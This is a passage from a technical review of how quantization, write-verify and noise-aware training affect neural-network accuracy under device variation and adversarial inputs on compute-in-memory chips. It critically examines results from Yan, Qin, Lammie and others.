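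8 bits: (1 + 4 + 16 + 64)·t / 255 = t/3.

On this kind of hardware, the worst deviation relative to the largest weight is the same for any even number of bits. An 8-bit weight has two more cells that can be wrong, but they hold its least significant digits and add little to the deviation.

Yan and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.06 and the bound on each weight to 0.03. These figures don't quite fit the formula, which gives a bound of 0.02 for a tolerance of 0.06, and 0.033 for the stopping threshold of 0.1 that they mention in the same sentence. The 0.06 comes from an earlier paper on write-verify, *SWIM* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2022), which used it as the tolerance and found that the remaining deviations had a standard deviation of 0.03. In that paper, 0.03 is the size of a typical deviation, and the largest is 0.06.

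Published figures for real devices vary too. Yan and colleagues cite work in which write-verify brought deviations below 3 per cent, but *Uncertainty Modeling of Emerging Device-based Computing-in-Memory Neural Accelerators* (2021) reports an error below 1 per cent after write-verify. The bound of 0.03 could be about three times too large for good devices.

A deviation of 0.03 is also larger than it sounds. The figure most naturally means a fraction of the largest weight, and most weights are much smaller than that. If the weights in a layer follow a bell curve and the largest lies five standard deviations from zero, then 3 per cent of the largest weight is 15 per cent of a standard deviation. A deviation of that size could change the sign of many weights near zero.

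### Turning a count of errors into a search

Let f be the network, W its trained weights, ΔW the deviations, x a test image and y its correct label. The task is to choose ΔW so as to

minimize the number of images for which f(W + ΔW, x) = y,

while no single deviation exceeds 0.03 in either direction.

Gradient descent cannot work on this count directly. The count changes only when an image crosses a class boundary and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Yan and colleagues therefore replaced it with a sum of margins. Each image contributes

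p(x) = max( score of the correct class − highest other score, 0 ).

An image's contribution to the sum falls as the deviations narrow its margin, so the search can measure progress before the predicted label changes. Once another class overtakes the correct one, the contribution stays at zero. If the sum reaches zero, the network misclassifies every image, ignoring ties.

They considered seven such functions, including the ordinary training error, and chose this one because it worked best in their experiments. It follows the same idea as the Carlini–Wagner attack on inputs. In the formula printed in 2022, the two scores are swapped, which would make the search raise accuracy. *Compute-in-Memory based Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2023), a longer version of the study, gives the correct sign in its list of candidate functions.

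The limit of 0.03 still has to enter the calculation. Yan and colleagues added it to the quantity that gradient descent minimizes:

c · Σ p(x) + ( largest deviation − 0.03 ).

The constant c sets how strongly the search prioritizes errors over small deviations. A larger c gives lower accuracy and larger deviations. A binary search found the largest c that kept every deviation within 0.03. Each step ran the descent with a trial value of c, then moved to a smaller value if the largest deviation exceeded 0.03 and to a larger one otherwise. The final values ranged from 10^−3 for LeNet to 10^−10 for ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet.

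Like any attack, this search can miss the worst case, and it did so for ConvNet, a plain convolutional network. The 2023 version adds a faster search that starts from zero deviation and repeatedly moves every weight by a small fixed step in the harmful direction until it reaches the bound. The faster search lowered ConvNet's accuracy to 1.51 per cent, compared with 4.27 per cent for the original search. The original search lowered accuracy further on LeNet (7.35 per cent, compared with 11.31 for the faster search) and on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 (0.00 per cent, compared with 2.03).

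### Results for six quantized networks

Yan and colleagues compared their search for bad chips with two other methods. One was a Monte Carlo simulation with 100,000 random draws. The other was a version of PGD that changes weights instead of inputs, adapted from *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021). The table gives accuracy in per cent, with weights and activations quantized to the number of bits shown. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

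| Data and network | Bits | No deviation | Worst of 100,000 random draws | Weight PGD | New search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 4 | 99.12 | 97.34 | 13.44 | 7.35 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 4 | 85.31 | 60.12 | 10.00 | 4.27 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8 | 95.14 | 88.77 | 10.00 | 0.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 8 | 65.23 | 25.33 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 8 | 69.75 | 43.98 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
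| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 8 | 71.59 | 66.43 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Among 100,000 simulated chips with randomly drawn weight deviations, the worst lost about six percentage points of accuracy running ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The directed search found a combination of deviations within the same bound that made the network misclassify every test image. For VGG-16, the random draws took 313,800 minutes (about 218 days) of computing, while the search took less than three days.

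In every row except LeNet's, the accuracy under weight PGD is exactly what guessing would give. A network that gives every image the same label also gets this accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of images in each class. PGD probably drove the networks into this state and got stuck, leaving images of that one class correctly classified. An attack that maximizes the ordinary training loss can keep raising it by making wrong answers more confident. This doesn't improve the margin function, so the new search has to target images that are still classified correctly.

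The results for LeNet fit this explanation. With the worst deviations the search found, the network labelled nearly all digits other than 1 as 1s. But it labelled about half of the real 1s as 2s and another tenth as 3s, which took accuracy below chance.

The damaged LeNet also assigned high confidence to its mistakes. Its confidence, which Yan and colleagues measured as the softmax probability of the chosen class, averaged 0.90 on the images it misclassified and 0.47 on the few it got right. The undisturbed network's confidence is almost always close to 1. A common safeguard passes low-confidence decisions to a person or a backup system. On this chip, it would let most of the errors through and stop many of the correct answers.

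Most of the weight deviations in the damaged network were either zero or as large as the bound allowed (65 per cent of them, according to the 2023 version). Deviations at the bound are expected when small errors add up with matching signs, because a deviation that pushes a score in a harmful direction does the most harm when it is as large as possible. The weights with zero deviation probably have little influence, for example because their inputs are nearly always zero. The search changed weights in the convolutional layers and the last layer more often than in the layers between, which suggests that write-verify effort would be more useful on some layers than on others.

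Yan and colleagues also concluded that deeper networks are more vulnerable, because ResNet-18 fell further than ConvNet on CIFAR-10. The evidence for this is weak. The faster search later lowered ConvNet's accuracy to 1.51 per cent, which leaves a gap of about 1.5 percentage points, and the two networks also differ in bit width. The table also cannot show whether 4 bits are safer than 8, because the two 4-bit networks, which kept slightly more accuracy, are smaller than the 8-bit ones.

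### What the results say about quantization

Yan and colleagues called quantization ineffective because they quantized every network in their experiment and the accuracy of every one collapsed. The 2023 version repeats the claim, again without a full-precision control.

Part of the claim holds even without that control. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so at a bound of 0.03 quantization can have raised worst-case accuracy by at most 7.35 points for LeNet, 1.51 for ConvNet, and 0.06 for the four larger networks. Quantization is therefore not a reliable way to keep these networks working under the worst deviations of this size.

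Without a full-precision control, the published results don't show whether quantization helps or harms. A full-precision ResNet-18 might collapse at a third of the deviation that breaks the 8-bit version, in which case quantization would be a real help to a designer with accurate memory cells. Or it might tolerate a larger deviation, which would mean quantization was doing harm. Testing a full-precision network at 0.03 would probably not settle the question, because both networks could have 0 per cent accuracy there.

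An experiment that could settle it would look something like this:

- Train otherwise matched networks at full precision and at 8, 6, 4 and 2 bits, several times each.
- Add the deviations after rounding the weights, with the same bound for every version, and raise the bound in small steps from 0.0005 to 0.03. The result to report is the largest bound at which a network stays within, say, five points of its clean accuracy.
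- Quantize the weights alone in one set of networks and both weights and activations in another, to see how much of the error the rounded activations absorb.
- Run several searches from several starting points, and apply the worst deviations found for each network to all the others.

The last step guards against gradient masking, which can hamper searches over weights as well as inputs. Masking cannot explain accuracy falling to zero, but at small bounds it could make a quantized network seem more robust than it is. Deviations carry over easily between versions of a network because each version has the same list of weights.

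The full-precision control should appear both with and without clipping, because clipping can reduce weight errors even without quantization. Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 1.0 but hardly any exceed 0.5. Quantization-aware training may clip the range at 0.5, and the chip can then use its full range of cell values for weights up to 0.5. The same cell tolerance now causes half the error in each weight. This would be a real advantage on the chip, but a designer could get it by clipping a full-precision network in the same way.

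Nobody appears to have published this comparison for device variation. The nearest results come from research on how well networks generalize to new data. Researchers in this field often measure how sharply a network's error rises when its weights change, and regard a slow rise (a "flat" loss landscape) as a good sign. *QGen* (2024) compares quantized and full-precision versions of several networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, in part by adding worst-case changes to the weights. The quantized versions had flatter loss landscapes, which is the best available hint that quantization might help.

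*Sharpness-aware Quantization for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports the opposite, that the loss landscape is much sharper at low precision. The two studies may be measuring different things. The 2021 paper considers changes to the full-precision weights before rounding, where a small change can push a weight to the next grid value. In a crossbar, the deviation comes after rounding, so it can't have this effect.

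*QGen*'s main measure of flatness scales the weight changes to the size of the weights, because their overall size differs greatly between bit widths. That is sensible for studying generalization, but in Yan and colleagues' model a cell's error does not depend on the value it stores, so a network with small weights gets no smaller errors unless the chip also rescales its range. Flatness also describes the training error, which can rise a good deal before any predicted label changes. I would trust a direct test of accuracy, even on one small network, more than either result.

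### Tighter tolerances

If deviations of 0.03 are too large, the obvious remedy is to program the cells more precisely. Yan and colleagues lowered the bound on the deviations until the worst accuracy they could find was at most five percentage points below the accuracy without deviations.

| Data and network | Bound needed | Accuracy with no deviation (%) | Worst accuracy found at that bound (%) |
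|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.009 | 99.12 | 97.31 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 0.003 | 86.47 | 82.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.005 | 95.60 | 92.11 |

The worst-case accuracy of ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet was below 20 per cent even at a bound of 0.001, and Yan and colleagues considered any tighter bound impractical. Devices with errors just under 1 per cent would therefore be nearly good enough for LeNet but not for the other three.

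Programming weights this precisely takes time. In *SWIM*, Yan and colleagues report an average of 10 write cycles per weight for a tolerance of 0.06, and cite an estimate of more than a week to program a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. That network has 11.2 million weights, so a week allows about 54 milliseconds for each. How much longer a tighter tolerance would take depends on how well the device converges. If every rewrite were a fresh random draw, a tolerance ten times tighter would need roughly ten times as many rewrites, and a week would become more than two months. Real write-verify moves the value towards its target, so it should need fewer rewrites than this, but random variation in each pulse still limits how finely the value can be adjusted.

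### Training against deviations

The other remedies change the training. Variation-aware training adds random deviations to the weights at each step, so the network learns to work with them. Adversarial training, as used here, runs the search for the worst deviations at each step and trains the network with them in place. The table shows worst-case accuracy in per cent at a bound of 0.03, averaged over three training runs. It has two columns for variation-aware training because the figures in the 2022 and 2023 papers differ for what seems to be the same experiment.

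| Data and network | Ordinary training | Variation-aware (2022) | Variation-aware (2023) | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 7.35 | 18.58 | 81.58 | 98.26 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 4.27 | 63.71 | 3.71 | 67.09 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.00 | 32.84 | 2.84 | 34.84 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.00 | 3.57 | 3.57 | 7.41 |

The discrepancies look like misprints, since 18.58 and 81.58 differ by two swapped digits, and 63.71 and 32.84 become the later figures, 3.71 and 2.84, when the first digit is dropped. It is hard to tell which version is right. Yan and colleagues kept the preprint's figures in the conference version of the 2022 paper, where they call adversarial training only "slightly more effective", which fits the 2022 column. But according to the text of the 2023 version, variation-aware training improves ConvNet by at most 10 points, which rules out 63.71. Until somebody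 repeats the experiment, the benefit of variation-aware training for worst-case accuracy is unknown for the first three networks.

The adversarial column is the same in both papers and shows almost complete recovery for LeNet, partial recovery for the two CIFAR-10 networks and hardly any for Tiny ImageNet. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 13 points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and one larger than the average on Tiny ImageNet.

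Another result in the 2023 version casts doubt on the 67 per cent for ConvNet. In that version, Yan and colleagues introduce A-TRICE, a method that combines adversarial training with a kind of random noise designed to improve percentile accuracy. They say that plain adversarial training is a special case of it. One row of their ConvNet table gives 1.51 per cent for ordinary training and 10.13 per cent for A-TRICE. The row almost certainly refers to a bound of 0.03, because the faster search had also found exactly 1.51 per cent at that bound.

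A-TRICE includes adversarial training as a special case, so it should not score 57 points lower. One possible reason is that A-TRICE finds its deviations in a single step during training, which may prepare the network less well than a full search. Another is that the original search works badly on adversarially trained networks. In that case the 67 per cent figure is too high, just as weak attacks on inputs made binary networks look robust. Running both searches on the same trained networks would show which explanation is right.

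Adversarial training seems to help at small deviations. ConvNet tolerated a bound of 0.005 and ResNet-18 one of 0.008, roughly 1.7 times the bounds they needed after ordinary training for about the same loss of accuracy. However, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by two to three points. The looser bounds would shorten programming, but both are still far below 0.03.

### How likely the worst case is on a real chip

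The 2022 paper argues that safety-critical systems must consider the worst case "regardless of its likelihood". But a year later, in *Improving Realistic Worst-Case Performance of NVCiM DNN Accelerators*, the same group (Yan, Qin and colleagues, 2023) put the chance of such a case below 10^−100 and wrote that engineers can safely ignore it in common natural environments. They cite the 2022 paper for this figure, but that paper does not estimate the likelihood.

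A probability of 10^−100 is, if anything, far too high for the exact worst pattern. LeNet has about 105,000 weights. If half of them have to deviate in one particular direction, and each is equally likely to go either way, the chance that all of them do so is 2^−52,500, or about 10^−15,800. A chance of 10^−100 would correspond to only 332 weights.

But a chip could fail without matching the worst pattern exactly, so it is more useful to calculate how close random deviations are likely to come. Suppose each of those 52,500 deviations is independent and equally likely to take any value within the bound. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that their combined effect in the worst direction reaches even a tenth of its maximum is at most about 10^−114. A tenth of the maximum is roughly the effect of the worst pattern at a bound of 0.003, and LeNet lost less than two points at three times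 that bound. In practice, random deviations will therefore never reproduce the collapse by aligning with the worst pattern.

This covers one damaging pattern, and a network may have many. Even without a search, the worst random draws in the results table lowered accuracy by 25 points for ConvNet and 40 for ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet. These losses are a more immediate concern for a manufacturer than the fall to zero. After 100,000 simulated draws, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 chips in 100,000 would fall below the lowest accuracy drawn. That still allows up to 30 such chips in a million, and random sampling alone cannot show how inaccurate they would be.

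All of these estimates assume that cells deviate independently. Yan and colleagues assume this in each of their papers, but note that manufacturing defects cause deviations that are correlated within a region of a chip or across the whole chip. If one defect makes an entire array read too high, thousands of deviations have the same sign, and the calculation with coin tosses no longer applies. Such a shift raises every sum in a layer with non-negative inputs. It might do little harm if all the class scores rise together, or a lot if they do not. The group's simulations do not include correlated deviations, which seem to me the most likely way for a real chip to come near the worst case.

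Deliberate interference is the other exception. Someone who controls a chip's programming could store the worst pattern, and every cell would still pass write-verify because every deviation is within the tolerance.

Qin and colleagues grant that the extreme combinations may be "exceedingly rare", yet also call the dangerous ones "rare but plausible". "Exceedingly rare" fits the arithmetic better, at least for independent deviations.

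In 2022, Yan and colleagues advised testing the accuracy of every programmed chip used in a safety-critical system, instead of a random sample. This advice is sound whatever the true likelihood of the worst case. A chip as bad as the worst LeNet would be easy to catch, because with an accuracy of 7.35 per cent it has about two chances in a million of classifying five random test images correctly. Testing also takes much less time than programming the weights more precisely, because these memories are far faster to read than to write. The test has to be repeated during the chip's life, however, because the stored values can drift.

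## Random device variation in simulation and on in-memory chips

Random deviations will practically never produce the worst-case pattern. Manufacturers are usually concerned with how much accuracy ordinary chips lose to these deviations, and whether lower precision reduces that loss.

Bit width has little effect on the deviations themselves. Suppose each cell holds two bits and its error has a standard deviation of σ, measured in steps between neighbouring cell levels. Relative to the largest weight, the error of a whole weight then has a standard deviation of

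4 bits: σ · √(1² + 4²) / 15 = 0.27σ

8 bits: σ · √(1² + 4² + 16² + 64²) / 255 = 0.26σ.

If a 4-bit network tolerates random deviations on an in-memory chip better than an 8-bit one, the cause must be its training or the rounding of its activations.

### Bit width, mapping and scaling

Conductance cannot be negative, so a crossbar needs a way to represent negative weights. Kazemi, Alessandri and colleagues (2020) compared three methods in *A Device Non-Ideality Resilient Approach for Mapping Neural Networks to Crossbar Arrays*. One uses two cells per weight and subtracts the second from the first. Another uses one cell per weight and subtracts a shared reference column, set to the middle of the conductance range. Their own method subtracts each column's output from its neighbour's and needs only one extra column.

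They trained a VGG-9 classifier for CIFAR-10 at each precision from 1 to 6 bits per weight, with 8-bit activations. Then they added Gaussian (bell-curve) errors to the conductances, without retraining, and averaged the accuracy over 25 random draws. The reference column gave the lowest accuracy at every bit width. The neighbour method gave the highest at 1 to 3 bits, and two cells per weight gave the highest at 4 to 6. At 3 bits and 15 per cent variation, the neighbour method improved accuracy by an average of 10 per cent over the other two.

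The reference column performs poorly mostly because it limits the range of the weights. With two cells per weight, the largest weight equals a cell's full range, and the two cell errors combine to 1.4 times the error of one. With a reference column, the largest weight is only half that range, so a single cell's error is twice as large relative to the largest weight. Kazemi and colleagues attribute their own method's success at low precision to a constraint it places on the weights, which becomes tighter with fewer bits and limits overfitting. They did not test a full-precision network under variation or draw a conclusion about which bit width tolerates variation best.

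In *Column-wise Quantization of Weights and Partial Sums*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025) kept the bit width fixed and varied how many weights share a step size. Their ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 had 3-bit weights and activations, and the converters at the end of the columns returned a single bit. To simulate variation, they multiplied each weight by e^θ, where θ was normally distributed with mean zero. Separate step sizes for each column gave higher accuracy than coarser schemes from earlier work at every noise level they tried.

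That network was also the most accurate without noise, at 90.2 per cent against 89.2 for the best earlier scheme, so part of its lead under noise already existed without it. In this noise model the error is proportional to the weight, so changing the step size cannot reduce the relative error. The finer steps more likely helped by preserving more of the signal in the column outputs. Every network had the same precision, so the experiment did not test the effect of bit width.

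Only Wang, Borras and colleagues, in *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations*, tested full-precision and quantized networks under the same noise. They trained LeNet-5, VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at full precision and, with quantization-aware training, at 8 and 4 bits. During testing, they added Gaussian noise of equal strength to the output of every layer. They measured robustness by the midpoint noise level, which is the standard deviation of the noise at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its maximum to the accuracy of random guessing.

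They also compared two ways of choosing the step size for activations. In the table, "fitted" means that each activation, or group of activations, had its own step size, and "fixed" means that all of them shared a step size chosen in advance, which was 1.

| Precision and step size | VGG-11, clean accuracy (%) | VGG-11, midpoint noise | ResNet-18, clean accuracy (%) | ResNet-18, midpoint noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
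| Full precision | 87.7 | 0.154 | 87.0 | 0.495 |
| 8 bits, fitted | 87.2 | 0.024 | 87.3 | 0.452 |
| 4 bits, fitted | 86.5 | 0.031 | 86.8 | 0.281 |
| 8 bits, fixed | 82.2 | 0.200 | 87.0 | 0.557 |
| 4 bits, fixed | 82.6 | 0.177 | 86.7 | 0.605 |

Quantization made both networks less tolerant of noise when it used fitted steps, which are closer to normal practice. It made them more tolerant with a fixed step of 1, and larger fixed steps increased tolerance further until VGG-11 stopped learning at a step of 3 and ResNet-18 at 10. Going from 8 to 4 bits had no consistent effect. At the same fixed step, both bit widths round equally coarsely and differ only in where they clip.

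The benefit of large steps may have little to do with rounding. With a step of 8, any activation below 4 rounds to zero, so training has to produce large activations, and noise of a fixed size then matters less. A full-precision network could get the same advantage. In a plain ReLU network, multiplying the hidden activations by ten and dividing the last layer's weights by ten changes no answers but reduces the effect of noise in the hidden layers to a tenth. Wang and colleagues did not give their full-precision networks this advantage. The advantage may not exist for either kind of network on a real chip, because circuits have a maximum voltage and current, and larger activations would have to be scaled down to fit.

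The apparent benefit of quantization also disappeared when Wang and colleagues added noise during training. The midpoint level for LeNet-5 rose from 0.286 to 2.59 at full precision and from 0.357 to 2.34 at 8 bits. For ResNet-18 it rose from 0.495 to 3.02 at full precision and from 0.65 to 2.77 at 4 bits. A designer who trains with noise can therefore quantize with little loss of robustness, but should not expect to gain any. The training noise in these experiments was exactly as strong as the test noise, so a designer would have to know the noise strength in advance to train the same way.

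Storing fewer bits in each cell is more promising. Yan and colleagues modelled a four-level ferroelectric transistor whose errors are four times as large at the two middle levels as at the two outer ones. If the outer levels have an error of σ, a 4-bit weight stored in two such cells can have an error of up to 1.1σ relative to the largest weight. Storing the weight in four cells, with one bit in each and only the outer levels used, would reduce the maximum error to 0.2σ. This would double the number of cells but leave the network's bit width unchanged.

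### Why designers use percentile accuracy

Average accuracy doesn't show how badly some chips perform, and the worst case is so unlikely under independent errors that it is of little use as a design target. Percentile accuracy lies between the two, and random sampling can measure it. Only three chips fall below the 1st percentile in the usual 300 or so simulations, compared with 100 in the 10,000 that Yan and colleagues run, which is enough to estimate 1st-percentile accuracy to within about 0.9 percentage points.

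A manufacturer who tests every chip can also use percentile accuracy to calculate yield. If the 1st percentile is 95 per cent accuracy, rejecting every chip below that discards one in a hundred. Percentile accuracy is much less useful to a manufacturer who sells untested chips, because 10,000 chips in a million would fall below the 1st percentile, and their accuracy could be any amount lower.

### Training for the bad chips

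Yan and colleagues designed a training method, TRICE, to raise the 1st percentile. TRICE adds right-censored Gaussian errors to the weights, instead of the Gaussian errors used in ordinary variation-aware training. It replaces every value above a threshold, set at two standard deviations, with the threshold itself. To choose the strength of the noise, the method trains three copies of the network with different strengths, compares their 1st percentiles after each pass through the data, and narrows the range of strengths around the best one.

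The table gives the 1st-percentile accuracy of a 4-bit LeNet on MNIST, in per cent. The first column is the standard deviation of the cell errors.

| Cell error | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | TRICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| 0.05 | 93.3 | 97.5 | 98.1 |
| 0.10 | 70.7 | 95.6 | 96.0 |
| 0.20 | 19.8 | 66.0 | 77.8 |
| 0.30 | 8.6 | 23.1 | 38.5 |
| 0.40 | 6.1 | 10.4 | 17.9 |

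Random errors alone can thus greatly reduce a quantized network's accuracy. At a cell error of 0.10, one ordinary LeNet in a hundred scores below 71 per cent on a task where it normally scores 99 per cent. Training with any noise prevents most of this loss.

TRICE's largest gain over training with Gaussian noise is 15 points, at a cell error of 0.30, but even the improved network is too inaccurate to use there. At 0.05 and 0.10 the gain is half a point. Yan and colleagues regard errors of up to 0.40 as realistic, but their earlier work on write-verify found a standard deviation of 0.03 after programming. If both figures use the same scale, a carefully programmed chip belongs near the top of the table, where TRICE gains little. On CIFAR-10, TRICE improved on training with Gaussian noise by up to 25 points for VGG-8 and 26 for ResNet-18, both at 6 bits.

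The theory behind TRICE is weaker than its results. Yan and colleagues approximate the loss (the training error) as a quadratic function of one weight's deviation, and conclude that a steeper slope at the trained weight improves the percentile. They therefore want training noise with a nonzero mean, because it pushes the slope away from zero. But their approximation of the normal distribution holds only near its centre, and in the tail the conclusion reverses. For example, if the deviation Δ has a standard deviation of 1 and the loss rises by Δ²/2, the rise exceeds 3.3 on one chip in a hundred. With an added slope of 1, the loss rises by Δ + Δ²/2, which exceeds 5.0 on one chip in a hundred.

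Censoring at two standard deviations also shifts the mean by less than 1 per cent of a standard deviation. The same theory implies that left-censored noise should work equally well, but right-censored noise beat it, and every other type Qin and colleagues tried, by at least 8.8 points. In their 2026 summary, they explain the gain differently, saying that the extreme values of uncensored noise dominate training. But right-censoring changes only the top 2.3 per cent of values and leaves equally extreme negative values unchanged. Part of the gain may come from the search over noise strengths, because the Gaussian baseline always used the strength of the device errors. Running the same search for the baseline would show how much the censoring contributes.

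A-TRICE, the successor to TRICE, adds adversarial training. At each step, Yan and colleagues compute one loss with right-censored noise in the weights and another with the weights moved a single step in the most harmful direction, then train on a weighted sum of the two. They report that worst-case accuracy rose by up to 33 percentage points over ordinary variation-aware training. For ConvNet on CIFAR-10, with a bound on each weight that is most probably 0.01, worst-case accuracy was 12 per cent after ordinary training, 34 per cent with TRICE and 56 per cent with A-TRICE. At twice the bound, A-TRICE reached only 16 per cent. Clean accuracy fell by less than two points. Training for the percentile thus also improved worst-case accuracy, but even 56 per cent is too low for safety-critical use.

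The group has since returned to studying average accuracy. In *Sustainable Deployment of Deep Neural Networks on Non-Volatile Compute-in-Memory Accelerators*, Qin, Yan and colleagues (2025) run the network several extra times at each training step with stronger noise and subtract a small multiple of those outputs from the normal output. In tests with 8-bit weights and 200 simulated chips each, the largest gain in average accuracy over Gaussian noise training ranged from 3 to 47 points, depending on the network and data. The 47-point gain, for VGG-8 on MNIST, is partly due to the baseline often failing to train. At one high noise level, six of ten runs with Gaussian noise did not converge, while all ten runs with the new method did.

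### Verifying only the weights that matter

SWIM, short for selective write-verify, changes how weights are programmed onto the chip rather than how the network is trained. Many weights hardly affect the network's output, so SWIM ranks them by how much an error in each would raise the loss, verifies the most sensitive ones first and stops when the network reaches its accuracy target. If a tenth of the weights needed verification and the rest got a single write, the average number of write cycles per weight would fall from ten under full write-verify to 1.9.

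The ranking uses the Taylor expansion of the loss. For a small error Δ in one weight, the loss changes by about

f′·Δ + f″·Δ²/2,

where f′ and f″ are the first and second derivatives with respect to that weight. Random errors with a mean of zero cancel in the first term on average, which leaves f″σ²/2. Qin and colleagues note that simpler rules, such as verifying the largest weights or going layer by layer, predict the loss of accuracy poorly.

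This reasoning works for average accuracy, which Yan and colleagues say selective verification preserves. Qin and colleagues also present it as a remedy for rare failures, which is harder to accept. The error in an unverified weight has no set limit, so the bound of 0.03 used in the worst-case search no longer applies to most of the network. The ranking also scores each weight separately, whereas the worst case comes from thousands of small errors acting together. The 2026 summary presents SWIM and TRICE as complementary but contains no experiment that combines them.

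### Adversarial inputs on an analog chip

Noise in the hardware could also protect a network from attacks on its inputs, because the attacker cannot predict exactly what the chip will compute. Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, using IBM's HERMES Project Chip. The chip has 64 cores and room for about 4.2 million weights, which it stores in phase-change memory, whose material conducts better when crystalline.

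They trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, then retrained it with noise in the weights, and compared five versions:

| Version | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full precision | 88.4 |
| Full precision, retrained with noise | 87.8 |
| Digital, 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations | 86.6 |
| Simulated analog chip | 84.9 |
| Analog chip | 84.3 |

Lammie and colleagues used the PGD, Square and OnePixel attacks, the last of which changes only a few pixels. They measured each attack's success rate, the share of correctly classified images whose label it changes. On a full-precision network, a two-step PGD attack had a success rate of 85 per cent and a three-pixel attack 65 per cent. For all three attacks, success rates fell in the order of the table, from the highest on the original network to the lowest on the analog chip.

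The attack success rate makes the chip look slightly more robust than it is, because it excludes images that the chip gets wrong without an attack. If an attack changed half of each system's correct answers, the full-precision network would keep 44 per cent accuracy and the chip 42 per cent. The chip's test was also weaker, because Lammie and colleagues made its attack images on a simulated model of the chip, whereas they made the images for every other version on that version itself.

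They therefore ran a second test in which the attacker has full access to the chip. For PGD, the attacker sends 2,000 random inputs through each crossbar and estimates the weights that best fit the outputs. The attacker then computes the gradients on a software copy with these weights, using the recorded inputs of each layer. On 1,000 images, this attack did more damage than images made on the simulated chip, but less than a direct attack on the 4-bit digital version.

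### Separating the noise from the rounding

The chip adds random noise, and its 8-bit converters also round values. When Lammie and colleagues switched off all random noise in a simulation of the chip, rounding made the network only slightly harder to fool than it was in full-precision software, an effect they call negligible. So nearly all the protection that the chip added came from random noise.

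Noise in the column outputs also protected the network better than noise in the weights when each reduced accuracy by the same five points. Lammie and colleagues suggest that this is because output noise, unlike weight noise, does not scale with the input. It made no difference whether the errors were fixed at programming or changed with each calculation. Matching the chip's robustness with weight noise alone required a standard deviation of at least 0.125 times the largest weight, more than the 0.08 used in training.

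In the digital version, by contrast, rounding the retrained network to 4-bit weights seemed to make it harder to fool. The improvement could be real, or it could be due to masking, which also weakened the Square attack in Costa and Pinto's tests. Testing the 4-bit version on adversarial images made with the retrained full-precision network would help to settle this, but Lammie and colleagues do not report such a test.

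Retraining with noise improved robustness even before the network was put on a chip. Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2025), in *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks*, also report a significant improvement, even when the training accounts for the actual device faults only partly. Designers already have another reason to do this training, which is to recover accuracy on analog hardware. Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023) developed it for that purpose, for several types of network, in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*.

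However, the protection that randomness provides is fragile. Galloway and colleagues' randomly rounded network lost much of its apparent robustness when the attack ran for more steps, and an attacker with access to an analog chip can also run more steps. Averaging gradients over repeated measurements at each step is the obvious way to reduce the effect of the noise, but Lammie and colleagues describe no such attack. An attacker who can show the chip the same image many times also gets a new chance to cause an error each time, because the noise changes.

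The protection also shrinks as the hardware improves. *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems* (Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to make analog results more precise, including error-correcting codes and repeated digital refinement. Lammie and colleagues expect such progress to reduce robustness and suggest that designers could add noise deliberately, which would slightly reduce accuracy.

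### A language model on a simulated chip

Lammie and colleagues also attacked RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million weights, in simulation because it is far too large for the chip. The task was to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model's accuracy was 86.2 per cent at full precision, 82.7 in the 4-bit digital version and 82.0 on the simulated analog chip. They attacked it by replacing words while trying to preserve the meaning, and the attack succeeded least often on the simulated chip.

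This evidence is weaker than the evidence from images, because changing a few words can change the right answer. In one published example, Poirot replies "Ah, ma foi, no!", which contradicts the statement that he agreed. The attack changes "no" to "mage", which removes the contradiction. A model that then changes its answer has not made a mistake, but the attack still counts as a success. Another altered sentence is nearly gibberish. Comparing the versions is still somewhat useful because they all faced the same kind of attack, but the comparison measures sensitivity to changed words as much as robustness.

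### What random trials can say about the worst case

One bad draw in a random trial can prove that a network is fragile, because worst-case accuracy is no higher than the accuracy in that draw. Good draws are much weaker evidence of robustness, and their strength depends on how many there are. Kazemi and colleagues' 25 draws had a 22 per cent chance of including at least one chip from the worst 1 per cent. The 10,000 draws behind TRICE would include about 100 such chips, but have only a 1 per cent chance of including a chip as bad as the worst one in a million.

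Random trials can also rank designs differently from a directed search. In Yan and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, the worst of 100,000 random draws lowered VGG-16's accuracy by five points and ResNet-18's by 26, but the search brought both networks to almost zero within the same bound. The random trials are the relevant comparison for a manufacturer worried only about chance, but neither network would be safe if someone could choose the deviations.

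Running more draws in a simulation does not correct a wrong noise model. The simulations of device variation described here draw each error independently, so they would miss a defect that shifts a whole array. Hardware measurements include such effects. On the IBM chip, the measured accuracy was 84.3 per cent and the simulation predicted 84.9, which gives the simulation some support, but this comparison covers average behaviour on one chip. Checking a simulated 1st percentile against hardware would require measuring hundreds of chips.

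## Bit flips in stored weights at different bit widths

A flipped bit in digital memory can change a weight slightly or enormously, depending on the bit's position. The argument that quantization protects a network is strongest for these errors, because a bit flip cannot push an integer outside its range.

### One flip in an integer and in a floating-point weight

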